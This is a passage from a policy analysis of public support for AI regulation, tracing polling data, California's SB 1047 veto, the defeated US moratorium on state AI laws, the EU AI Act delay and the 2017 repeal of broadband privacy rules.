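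British polls show similar results. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 people in late 2024, and 72% said that laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier. In January 2025, a month before Kyle renamed UK AISI, YouGov questioned 2,344 adults for ControlAI, the campaign group that later drafted Alex Sobel's bill. In that poll, 87% favoured making developers prove their systems were safe before release, and 60% favoured outlawing AI more intelligent than humans.

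The AI Policy Institute, the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI all campaign for the kind of rules their poll respondents supported, which is a reason to treat their highest figures with care. But Fox News and a think tank devoted to competing with China found majorities of about the same size, so the sponsors' views can't explain the overall result.

### What people said mattered most

Every month Gallup telephones about a thousand Americans and asks them, without offering a list, what they think is the most important problem facing the country. Gallup has no category for AI answers. The nearest one, "advancement of computers/technology", never exceeded 1% between October and December 2025 (Gallup, 2026). In those months 26% to 28% named the government or poor leadership, and 24% to 35% named an economic problem. Respondents could give more than one answer, so those who named the cost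 of living could also have named AI.

Some worries about AI may have been counted under other categories. For instance, someone afraid of losing her job to a chatbot might have answered "unemployment". But only 3% of respondents gave that answer in December, so a large uncounted group of people worried about AI is unlikely.

In Britain, the economy, immigration and health dominated the equivalent YouGov and Ipsos polls in 2025, and AI was not among the leading answers.

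An issue can score low on Gallup's question and still have political force. Guns and abortion also drew 1% or less in the last three months of 2025, but American politicians still take gun owners seriously because they have organisations with members, money and a long record of punishing legislators who oppose them. In early 2025, the US executive order on AI and the testing institutes had no comparable organisations behind them, and no broad public concern to make up for that lack.

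### Agreement that costs nothing

Some people agree with almost any sensible-sounding proposal that a pollster reads out. In 2017 the Sentience Institute, which studies public attitudes to animals, found that almost half of American adults supported a ban on factory farming, although most of them presumably kept buying its products. When another research group, Rethink Priorities, asked its own versions of the institute's questions on animal farming, it found support closer to 15%. Polls probably overstate support for AI regulation by less, because a ban on factory farming would take away something respondents buy every week, while few of them expect to lose anything from safety tests on a frontier model.

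Even so, some AI poll results are so lopsided that they give a politician almost no information. In the Gallup survey, 97% agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules. In October 2026 Inquire, a Republican polling firm, tested ten AI measures on about 500 likely voters in Iowa and as many in Ohio. *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that every measure won at least 73% in both states. Government testing before release got 85% and 87%, well ahead of a ban on chatbots giving instructions for self-harm. Voters were probably endorsing the general idea of safety each time, since it's hard to believe that they had weighed these measures against each other and preferred government testing.

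Gallup, Axios and Fox News all mentioned a downside of regulation in their questions, either slower progress or a risk of falling behind China, so critics who often object that such questions leave out the downsides are only partly right. But slower progress is not a loss to anyone in particular, and none of these polls asked whether respondents would give up a tax cut, a job in their town or a product they already used. People may also want things that a government has to trade against each other. In the same Gallup survey in which 80% wanted to keep the safety rules, 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. A president who removes a rule in the name of beating China can therefore claim to be acting for a majority almost as large as the one that wanted the rule.

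Many of these opinions were also weak. Gallup surveyed 3,007 adults with Bentley University in May 2025 and found most of them neutral on whether AI does more harm than good. Voters in the Fox News poll who agreed on the need for care disagreed on who should regulate AI. In the other Gallup survey, 54% wanted the government to write the rules and 53% wanted companies to write them together. Someone content with either arrangement has little reason to be angry when the government drops its rules. The answer choices in a poll can also hide indifference. The Axios figures total 100%, which suggests that respondents couldn't answer "not sure", whereas 20% were unsure in the AI Policy Institute's poll for Transformer.

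### A preference without a party

The best evidence that people aren't stating these preferences just to be polite comes from an experiment that made them choose between policies. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. They showed each person pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. The proposals differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. The researchers varied these features systematically so they could work out how much each one affected the choice.

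Respondents chose safety-first proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation-first ones, about four times the effect of either of the other two features. Britons, Germans and Americans had the strongest preference for safety, while in China it was too weak to be statistically significant. The 12-point gap is much smaller than Gallup's 80% to 9%. The figures measure different things, because a person in the experiment might pick an innovation-first proposal for its other features, but the comparison gives some idea of how much support shrinks when people weigh safety against other considerations.

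Lundgren and Tallberg also asked all respondents how much they agreed that AI requires regulation. Support was higher among older, richer and better-educated people and among those who saw AI as a high risk. Political ideology made no measurable difference to this support or to which kind of proposal people preferred.

By contrast, *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025), which analysed a June 2023 telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany, found that support for legal requirements on AI depended strongly on political alignment and on whether people thought the EU's planned rules were adequate. This may not conflict with Lundgren and Tallberg's result. They used a general left-right scale, while the German study classed people by the party they intended to vote for, which can reflect what parties have said about a particular law. The German survey also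 covered only one country and took place two and a half years earlier.

In the United States, supporters of both parties held similar views on AI regulation. Gallup found 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans in favour of keeping safety rules. Earlier polling by the AI Policy Institute, reported in Tech Newsday's *US voters strongly prefer a cautious approach to AI*, found that slightly more Republicans than Democrats wanted policy to keep AI from quickly reaching superhuman abilities. Such agreement helps a legislator who needs votes from both parties to pass a bill. It is much less useful for punishing a government, because voters unhappy about a repeal need a rival candidate who has clearly promised a different policy. In 2024, a Republican who wanted careful AI development and voted against Trump over it would also have been voting against him on immigration, taxes and everything else.

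The seven-country survey doesn't show whether anyone would do that. Its published results cover people's preferences, but not how much AI mattered to them when voting, whether they knew of any existing AI policy, or what they would do if a government removed one. The survey did find that respondents with high incomes, degrees and professional or managerial jobs put safety ahead of innovation less strongly than everyone else did. Advocates who focused on persuading officials and advisers were therefore dealing with the kind of people who were, on average, somewhat less inclined to agree with them.

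### What a majority is worth in votes

A large majority can have little effect on an election. Suppose 1,000 people vote, of whom 700 favour a law on testing AI models, 200 oppose it and 100 have no view. One candidate promises to keep the law and the other to repeal it. Voters who decide on this issue back the candidate who shares their view, and everyone else splits evenly.

| Supporters who decide on the issue | Opponents who decide on the issue | Votes gained by keeping the law | Votes gained by repealing it | Effect on the margin |
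|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 7 | 2 | 0.5 points for keeping it |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 70 | 20 | 5 points for keeping it |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 7 | 20 | 1.3 points for repealing it |

If one voter in a hundred decides on the issue, a 50-point lead in the polls is worth half a point at the election. A candidate could easily make that up with a better advertisement, or with a donation from a company that wants the law gone. If one voter in ten decides on it, the same lead is worth five points, enough to decide many close races. But supporters outnumber opponents by three and a half to one, so if opponents are more than three and a half times as likely to vote on the issue, backing repeal wins a candidate more votes than it loses, even though the polls have not changed.

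Gallup's figures for late 2025 suggest that the United States was near the top row, though someone can vote on an issue without calling it the country's most important problem. The sum also leaves out money. An investor who opposes a law has only one vote but can also pay for a campaign that reaches a million people.

### SB 1047

California's Senate Bill 1047 tested this majority support shortly before the reversals of 2025. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. Its final version applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations (the threshold in Biden's order) and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, bring in outside auditors and report serious safety incidents. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that didn't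 comply. The bill went well beyond section 4.2 of Biden's order, which required only reports, and it would have been a statute rather than an executive order.

The AI Policy Institute polled Californians on the bill three times that summer. It found 59% in favour and 20% against in July, 65% to 25% in early August, and 70% to 13% at the end of August. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28% in favour and 46% against in its own poll.

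Much of the difference comes from how the questions were worded. In August the AI Policy Institute described a bill that would require companies to test advanced AI for safety and hold them liable if they failed to take appropriate precautions and their models caused a catastrophe. The Chamber told respondents that the bill would create a new state agency to determine how companies could develop AI models. It added that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for disobeying state bureaucrats, and that some people expected companies to move jobs and investment out of California.

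Supporters of the bill rightly complained that the Chamber's question was badly biased. The bill's main duties would not have applied to a startup that could not spend $100 million on training a model, and legislators dropped the proposed agency in August. The institute's description was much closer to the bill's text, but it gave respondents no argument against the bill, and hardly anyone will say that a company should escape liability for a catastrophe it could have prevented.

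The institute's last poll put net support for the bill at plus 57 points, while the Chamber's poll put it at minus 18. The 75-point gap suggests how far a pollster's short description could move people who had probably not heard of the bill before. Neither figure is a good estimate of what informed Californians would have thought. In a real campaign, voters would have heard both descriptions, and the industry could have afforded to repeat its own far more often.

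Both houses of the legislature passed the bill by wide margins in August. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, as did prominent California Democrats including Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the US House. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He said the bill singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings, and could give the public a false sense of security while smaller models did just as much harm. This objection is serious and he may have meant it, but a governor who expected voters to punish a veto would have had good reason to sign the bill and ask for amendments later. Newsom could not run for a third term, so Californians' main chance to punish him would come only if he sought another office.

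SB 1047 had organised supporters, including the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, which urged Newsom to sign it. Twelve days before the veto, he had gone to the union's headquarters to sign two laws against unauthorised digital copies of performers. Actors had asked for those laws to protect their livelihoods, and the union had fought a long strike in 2023 partly over the same subject. Its members had less at stake in a bill about catastrophes. The comparison is imperfect, because the two laws threatened the big AI developers much less than SB 1047 did. But as in the British copyright dispute, a politician accommodated artists with a concrete grievance and rejected a safety measure with larger but vaguer public support.

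Majorities in friendly polls were not enough to save the bill, even in a state governed by Democrats and with the bill already on the governor's desk. The episode does not prove that better-informed support would have saved it. A narrower successor became law a year later.

### AI as an election issue in 2026

Lundgren and Tallberg expected public preferences on AI to change as people felt its effects, much as opinion on nuclear power has responded to dramatic events. AI became an issue in the 2026 American midterm campaign, but its measured importance to voters depends heavily on how pollsters asked about it.

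Responses to Gallup's open-ended question had barely changed by the summer. Of the 1,200 adults it interviewed in July, fewer than 0.5% gave an answer in the technology category, as in every earlier month that year except April, when 1% did (Gallup, 2026). In September, Pew Research Center asked voters what they most wanted congressional candidates to talk about. The economy led with 29%, followed by government ethics with 9% and immigration with 7%, according to Financial Express' *US midterms 2026*.

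AI did better when pollsters included it in a list of issues. *JAV kadencijos vidurio rinkimai*, an article in the Lithuanian newspaper Kauno diena, reports that a September Emerson poll found AI regulation among the main factors in voters' decisions, along with the war with Iran, jobs, tariffs, petrol prices and immigration. In October, 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote, according to Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026). That put it eleventh of 16 issues, a point behind gun policy and slightly ahead of environment and climate policy. The economy came first with 84%.

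That 44% is too high to use in the sum above as the share of people who decide their vote on the issue, because respondents could call as many issues very important as they liked. Adding up Pew's percentages shows that the average voter chose about eight of the 16. Someone who cares about eight issues still has only one vote in each race, and the economy or health care will usually decide it.

The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found a similar order of priorities. KSAT's *Frustrated with Trump, voters overwhelmingly want change in Washington* (2026) reports that about eight in ten registered voters put the economy or the cost of living among their top issues, and about two-thirds said the same of health care and the Iran war. The National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war* reports that about four in ten said new laws on AI should be a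 high priority for the next Congress, roughly as many as chose investigating the Trump administration and half as many as chose lowering living costs. That is a respectable share for a subject that had barely registered a year earlier, but the size of the increase is unknown because pollsters had not asked the same question then.

Data centres provoked a stronger reaction than AI models did. Pew found that 61% of voters disliked political leaders who supported building data centres near them, and 43% disliked them "a lot". Only 8% liked them. Among Republicans, 44% disliked such leaders and 14% liked them. On the eve of the election, EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported another poll in which 72% opposed an AI data centre in their community. People who live near a proposed site know what they object to and which officials can stop it,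 so they come much closer to being a public constituency than people who tell a pollster that they favour safety testing. But a politician can satisfy them by blocking the data centre, without doing anything about how companies test their models.

By October, 54% of Democratic voters considered AI very important to their vote, against 34% of Republicans, according to Pew. Inquire's October poll suggests that Republican support for regulation was less solid than it had looked in 2025. Offered a choice between safety measures and fewer regulations, Iowa Republicans chose safety by only 50% to 39%, and Ohio Republicans by 56% to 38%. These are small samples from two states, and the question differed from Gallup's, so the results may reflect the starker choice more than a change in opinion.

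Inquire told candidates that championing "common-sense safety measures" would help them, since over 70% of respondents in each state said they would be more likely to vote for a Senate candidate who did so. Respondents gave up nothing by agreeing, and the same kind of answer had misled people about the polls of 2023 to 2025. Inquire also did not disclose in its memo who paid for the survey. Voters were divided over which party to trust on AI. The parties tied at 43% each in Iowa, and Republicans led by 43% to 39% in Ohio. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican lead nationally in a September New York Times/Siena poll. Voters who wanted stricter AI rules on 3 November therefore could not rely on party and had to find out where individual candidates stood.

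## Laws passed by legislatures: the failed ban on US state AI laws and the delay of the EU AI Act

The measures that were reversed in early 2025 rested on executive decisions or non-binding texts. American states and the European Union, by contrast, had passed AI laws through their legislatures. In 2025 the technology industry and its allies in government tried to override or delay these laws too. By December 2026 Congress had repeatedly declined to override the state laws, but the EU had postponed a large part of its AI Act by a year or more.

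### A ten-year ban inside a budget bill

Congress can override state law with federal law, which is called preemption. Normally a federal rule replaces the state ones, as happened with food labels in 1990. The May 2025 proposal included no federal rule to replace the state laws. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models, systems or automated decisions systems", according to the text quoted by Axios (2025).

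Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had suggested a moratorium in a blog post a year earlier. In early 2025 the White House invited comments on its planned AI policy, and OpenAI, Meta, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz all asked it to override state AI laws, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. These written requests support the lobbying explanation for the ban, whereas similar evidence is missing for the revocation of Biden's order. Congress went further than several of the companies had asked. Google, for example, wanted a national framework to replace the state laws. An unnamed lobbyist told Obsolete that the larger companies all wanted the ban but had worried about looking greedy. Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly opposed the ban as "far too blunt an instrument".

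Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, put the clause into the budget bill, Trump's main legislative project of the year. It was in a section that gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernise its computers. The committee approved it by 29 votes to 24 (Bracy, *Proposed federal moratorium on US state-level AI regulation passes House committee*). The House passed the whole bill on 22 May by 215 to 214. By then the Rules Committee had exempted any state law that carried a criminal penalty (Hendrix and Lima-Strong, 2025, *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*).

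*Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3 to 1 Margin*, from the conservative Institute for Family Studies, describes the public as unaware of the clause when the House voted. Guthrie later admitted that he had not discussed it enough with members of his own party. Until then, the plan had relied on the same lack of attention that had made Biden's order easy to revoke.

### How the Senate softened it

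The budget bill needed only a simple majority in the Senate, instead of the 60 votes that most bills need to overcome a filibuster, but Senate rules bar such bills from including measures that are mainly about something other than the budget. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore made the ban a condition of federal funding and called it a "temporary pause". A state that wanted a share of $500 million in new broadband grants would have to stop enforcing its AI laws. A state that took any of the new money and then broke the condition also risked losing its share of an existing $42.5 billion broadband programme.

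Cruz's change got the clause past the Senate's parliamentarian, to the surprise of lobbyists on both sides, but it shifted the burden onto Republican states. Obsolete calculated that Montana's share of the larger programme equalled 22% of its state budget, compared with 0.3% for New York. New York could therefore have turned the money down and kept its AI laws much more easily than Montana.

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, had objected to the ban since May. Her state had passed the ELVIS Act to protect artists from AI imitations. According to TIME (2025), her main concerns included children's safety online and the Nashville music industry. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed on a compromise that cut the ban to five years and exempted state laws on child sexual abuse material, children's safety online, and the use of a person's name, voice or likeness.

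The exemptions covered a state law only if it did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and a company could have asked a court to decide that almost any rule did. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, concluded that the new text probably failed to protect the laws it was meant to exempt. In IAPP's *A view from DC*, a column for privacy professionals, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan traces Blackburn's change of mind to a letter in which 130 organisations made the same point about child-safety laws. Cruz would not remove the wording, and Blackburn withdrew from the deal the next day.

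That night Blackburn joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in proposing to strike the clause altogether. Cruz offered to accept this by voice vote, which would have left no record of how each senator voted, but Blackburn asked for a recorded vote, according to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025). Early on 1 July the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. Cruz voted to remove his own provision, and only Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, voted to keep it.

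The moratorium had much more support than the vote count suggests. A few days earlier, the White House's technology advisers and the Republican leaders of both chambers supported it. Opponents needed about four Republicans to join the Democrats, and they had roughly that many. Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul had reportedly signed a letter against the clause, and Susan Collins co-sponsored the amendment. Once the compromise had failed, the other Republicans had no reason to go on record supporting an unpopular measure that was going to lose.

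### Who defeated it

State officials probably did the most to defeat the ban on state AI laws. In a letter of 27 June, 17 Republican governors praised the rest of the bill but asked congressional leaders to remove the provision, complaining that Congress was "burying" it without public debate. They pointed to their own laws, such as Arkansas's ban on sexually explicit AI images of real people and Utah's rule that people must be told when they are dealing with an AI. Forty state attorneys general and legislators from all 50 states also objected, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. These officials had written the threatened laws or had to enforce them. Many also opposed any federal intrusion on state powers and might have objected just as firmly if the provision hadn't been about AI.

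The populist wing of Trump's movement was angry about the ban. Mike Davis, a conservative activist, went on Steve Bannon's podcast to denounce an "AI amnesty" for big technology companies and told viewers to call their senators. He also texted Trump, advising him to stay neutral, according to the Associated Press account in Broadband Breakfast's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025). Trump never took a specific position on the ban, as Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025) noted, although his commerce secretary and his AI adviser both promoted it. Davis himself claims the credit for Trump's silence, so his influence is hard to verify. But that silence allowed Republican senators to oppose the ban without defying Trump.

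Child-safety and consumer groups ran the public campaign. Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate* (2025) describes a petition the group organised with Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and others. In MacKenzie's *Senate Votes Down AI Law Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill*, ARI says it helped collect over 25,000 petitions and organise a coalition of more than 130 groups and another of 260 state legislators. Demand Progress, another campaign group, says its campaigns led more than 100,000 people to warn Congress about reckless AI policies. These are the groups' own counts, and they probably overlap.

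The petition's 60,000 signatures came to 600 per senator, too few to call a mass movement. Polls found that voters opposed the ban by about three to one, but more than a quarter were unsure, and nothing suggests that senators expected to lose their seats over it. Public pressure worked because it reached senators alongside objections from governors and activists whom Republicans already had to take seriously. The petition's sponsors could also name something that people would lose. A parent who had never heard of preemption could understand that her state might no longer be able to act against an app that produced sexual images of her daughter.

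The bill's narrow margins gave each objector unusual power. It passed the House by one vote in May and eventually passed the Senate 51 to 50, with Vance breaking the tie. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene said she would oppose the bill if it returned to the House with the moratorium in it. Trump and the Republican leaders cared far more about the tax cuts than about the AI clause, so they had little reason to risk the bill to keep that clause.

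The governors do not fit the definition of a public constituency, because they are part of government. But the coalition as a whole acted like one, and no similar coalition defended the reporting requirements in Biden's order.

But most of these defenders were not protecting laws against catastrophic risk. Public Citizen thought the ban would probably override more than 200 state laws, and the attorneys general listed deepfakes, rent-setting algorithms and phone scams. New York's RAISE Act, which would make developers of the most powerful models assess and test for severe risks, had passed the legislature only that June, and the governor had not yet signed it. The Blackburn–Cruz compromise had exemptions for children and musicians but none for laws like the RAISE Act. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *AI Moratorium Stripped from BBB* that the deal "still outright bans anything that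 would help where it counts".

If Cruz had given up the phrase about undue burdens, Blackburn might well have kept to their deal, and Congress could have frozen state laws on frontier models for five years while leaving the more popular laws in force. Frontier safety laws survived partly because the ban also threatened so many other laws. AI safety advocates deserve some credit too, since ARI and Encode, which both work on the risks of advanced AI, helped build the broader coalition.

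### Three more attempts at preemption

Supporters of preemption tried again within five months. On 18 November 2025 Trump called for "one Federal Standard", in a post quoted by JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025), and Republican leaders considered adding a ban on state AI laws to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. Trump was now openly in favour, so Republican critics of the ban had to oppose him directly. The governors of Arkansas, Utah and Florida did so, as Justin's *Republican Governors Criticize Trump Push to Ban State AI Rules* reports, and 36 attorneys general signed a new letter, published in the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* (2025). The campaign against the ban also drew in parents, faith leaders and unions, according to MacKenzie's *AI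 Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*.

On 2 December Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, gave up on adding the ban to the defence bill, which he said "wasn't the best place" for it, according to Insurance Journal's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). The second defeat is better evidence of the coalition's strength than the first, because a defence bill, unlike the tax bill, does not depend on one or two votes from the president's party, and because Trump's neutrality no longer protected the dissenters.

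In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the "onerous" ones. The order also barred states with such laws from some federal broadband money. Trump had brought back, without Congress, a version of the funding condition that the Senate had voted to remove.

An executive order can't repeal a state law. The administration has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute, or use money to get the state to drop it. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue over the order, and by June 2026 the administration's effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). States kept legislating. In May the Computer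 & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it.

The White House returned to Congress on 20 March 2026 with a framework for a national law, this time offering something in exchange for preemption. Lennett (2026), in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*, describes protections for children, for people's voices and likenesses, and for household energy bills, together with preemption of state laws that "impose undue burdens". States would keep their general laws on child and consumer protection. Blackburn proposed a similar bill of her own. She had objected to preemption only if it removed state protections before Congress had replaced them, and the new framework was designed to win over people like her. It offered much less to those who wanted rules for frontier models, because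 it opposed any new federal body to regulate AI.

In June two members of the House, Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, tried to fill that gap by publishing the Great American AI Act, the draft that also contained the larger budget for CAISI. It would have made the biggest developers publish safety plans and hire independent auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. In return, states would have lost the power for three years to regulate how companies develop models, though not how people use them. On paper, frontier safety would have gained, since the federal duties went well beyond what Biden's order had required. But Liz Shuler, the president of the AFL-CIO, America's main union federation, rejected "any attempt to tie the hands of states", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Brad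 Carson of ARI called the preemption clause a "generational mistake". The co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", as Hendrix (2026) reported in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It covers only developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold from Biden's order. One clause would have stopped states from adding "new substantive obligations" on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, after Democrats had won the House, Trahan released a summary that replaces this with "floor" preemption, which lets states keep or pass rules stricter than the federal ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted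 ten days later that the full text had not appeared.

A federal floor would give safety advocates most of what they want and remove the industry's main reason to support a federal law. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, wants a single national standard. At a panel on 1 December, he warned that differing rules would burden small businesses most. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, answered that "three years is a lifetime in AI". *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia and Alan Butler, a privacy advocate, doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive law within a year, and that Schruers questioned how much any law would cover.

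The 2025 fight had a lasting effect on these negotiations. Joel Thayer, who runs a technology policy group in Washington, said in October that opponents now label even modest preemption proposals "a gift to big tech" before anyone has discussed their effects. Evan Swarztrauber, a former adviser at the federal communications regulator, thought that broad preemption was no longer politically possible but that Congress could still pass a version limited to safety testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI* (2026) reports both views. If Swarztrauber is right, state laws on frontier models are the ones still at risk, because they have the fewest voters, artists or parents behind them.

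### Europe's delay

The EU's AI Act had a stronger legal basis than any other measure in this field. It is a regulation, which applies directly in all 27 member states, and the European Parliament passed it in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46. It took effect that August, but its duties were to begin in stages:

- in February 2025, bans on a few practices, such as scoring citizens by their social behaviour
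- in August 2025, duties for developers of general-purpose models
- in August 2026, duties for "high-risk" uses, including recruitment, credit decisions and policing
- in August 2027, duties for AI inside products that already have to meet EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

The EU's first retreat was on a different text, the AI Liability Directive. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, had proposed it in 2022 to help people sue when an AI system harmed them. A court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system and, in some cases, presumed that the company's breach of its duties had caused the damage. In February 2025, in the week of the Paris summit, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Axel Voss, the German conservative who was steering the text through Parliament, protested without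 success. The directive, like Britain's promised AI bill, was still only a plan. Neither Parliament nor the governments had adopted it, so nobody had to vote to withdraw it.

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses and general-purpose models. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, had already called for a pause. The Commission's spokesperson told the companies there would be no pause. In September Mario Draghi, whose report on Europe's weak competitiveness had shaped the Commission's programme, asked for a halt to the high-risk duties. On 19 November the Commission proposed a package of amendments, called the Digital Omnibus, that would delay those duties.

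The Commission also had a practical reason for the delay. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following European technical standards, but the committees writing those standards had fallen far behind, and several governments had not yet named the authorities that would enforce the rules. A hospital or a bank would therefore have risked large fines in August 2026 without knowing exactly what an inspector would check. Opponents of the Act made good use of this problem, but it was real, and some people who wanted the Act to work also preferred a delay to a chaotic start.

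The Omnibus came into force in July 2026, days before the high-risk duties would have begun. It delayed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028.

The duties for general-purpose models remained in force. Developers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order, poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

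Companies had asked for relief from both sets of duties and got it mainly for high-risk uses. One reason may be that the general-purpose duties had already applied since August 2025, and most of the leading developers, though not Meta, had signed a code of practice on how to meet them. European governments also had more reason to listen to the many European manufacturers, banks and employers that would have had to comply with the high-risk rules than to the handful of mostly American developers affected by the heaviest general-purpose duties.

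Consumer organisations, digital-rights groups and trade unions defended the Act, and more than a hundred of them signed a joint protest shortly before the Commission published the Omnibus. Members of Parliament who had negotiated the original law also objected. These defenders had expertise and some votes in Parliament, and they may have helped limit the changes. But the Commission is not directly elected, the next European elections are not due until 2029, and the national governments that could have blocked the delay mostly wanted it.

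### Why one set of laws held

Both attempts needed a vote by legislators, so legal form alone can't explain the different results. The need for a vote did give the laws' defenders time to respond, since the moratorium was before Congress for about seven weeks and the Omnibus took eight months. American defenders used that time to recruit governors, but European defenders had nobody comparable to recruit because the officials who would have to enforce the Act were among those asking for a delay.

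The American proposal was also much more extreme than the European delay. A ten-year ban on state AI laws, with no federal rule to replace them, alarmed people who would have accepted a short delay, and it threatened laws that already protected people. In Europe, no job applicant had yet used the high-risk rules to challenge a rejection, so the delay didn't take away a familiar protection. If Congress did nothing, the state laws would stay as they were, but if the EU did nothing, complicated duties would take effect before the standards were ready.

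In 2024, Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI that was much like the EU AI Act. Governor Jared Polis signed it with open misgivings, and companies complained about the cost of complying. The law was due to take effect in February 2026, but in August 2025, less than two months after the US Senate voted down the ban on state AI laws, Colorado's own legislature postponed it to the end of June 2026.

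## Net neutrality and broadband privacy: popular internet rules that were repealed

Few people had felt any effect from the high-risk AI rules that Colorado and the EU postponed. The American net neutrality and broadband privacy rules are a stronger test of whether public support protects a policy, because they governed a service that most households pay for every month. In polls, more than 80% of Americans supported each rule, but Republicans had voted to repeal both by the end of 2017.

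Net neutrality requires internet providers such as Comcast and Verizon to treat all lawful websites and apps alike, without blocking them, slowing them down or charging them for faster delivery. The broadband privacy rule barred the same companies from selling customers' browsing histories without their consent. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) made both rules. The president nominates its five members and picks the chair, and at most three members can come from one party, so the party that wins the White House normally gets a majority eventually.

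### Eleven days in 2017

The FCC adopted the privacy rule on 27 October 2016 by three votes to two. Mike Doyle, a Democratic congressman, summarized its requirements in a House debate (Congressional Record, *Providing for Congressional Disapproval of a Rule*, 2017). Providers had to ask customers before selling their browsing history, app use or other sensitive information. They also had to take reasonable care of the data and tell customers quickly if someone stole it. They could still use the data for advertising if the customer agreed.

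Twelve days after the FCC's vote, Trump won the presidency and Republicans kept both chambers of Congress. The Senate voted to repeal the rule on 23 March 2017 by 50 to 48, and the House followed on 28 March by 215 to 205, according to LegiScan's *Votes*. Trump signed the repeal on 3 April, before the rule's protections had taken effect for customers.

Marsha Blackburn, who later helped to defeat the ban on state AI laws, led the House debate for the repeal. She argued that the FCC had taken over a job that belonged to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and that having two privacy regulators would confuse everyone. Providers complained that Google and Facebook faced no such rule, which was a fair point about consistency. Doyle replied that an appeals court had left the FTC with no authority over mobile broadband companies, so repeal would open a gap. He also said that Washington lobbyists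 had requested the repeal in writing and that no company would put its name to it. He challenged members to ask at their next town-hall meeting who wanted internet providers to sell personal data without permission, and who would vote for a politician who allowed it.

Most Americans opposed repealing the privacy rule. On 31 March HuffPost, which Verizon owned at the time, and YouGov surveyed 1,000 adults. Only 6% thought providers should be able to share sensitive data without permission, and 83% thought they should not. Asked about the repeal bill, 74% wanted Trump to veto it and 11% wanted him to sign it. Even when told that Republicans in Congress had passed the repeal, 72% of Republicans wanted the rule to take effect. Consumer Reports (2017) worded its question differently in a telephone survey that May and found six in ten against letting providers sell or share data, so 83% is probably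 near the top of the range of estimates.

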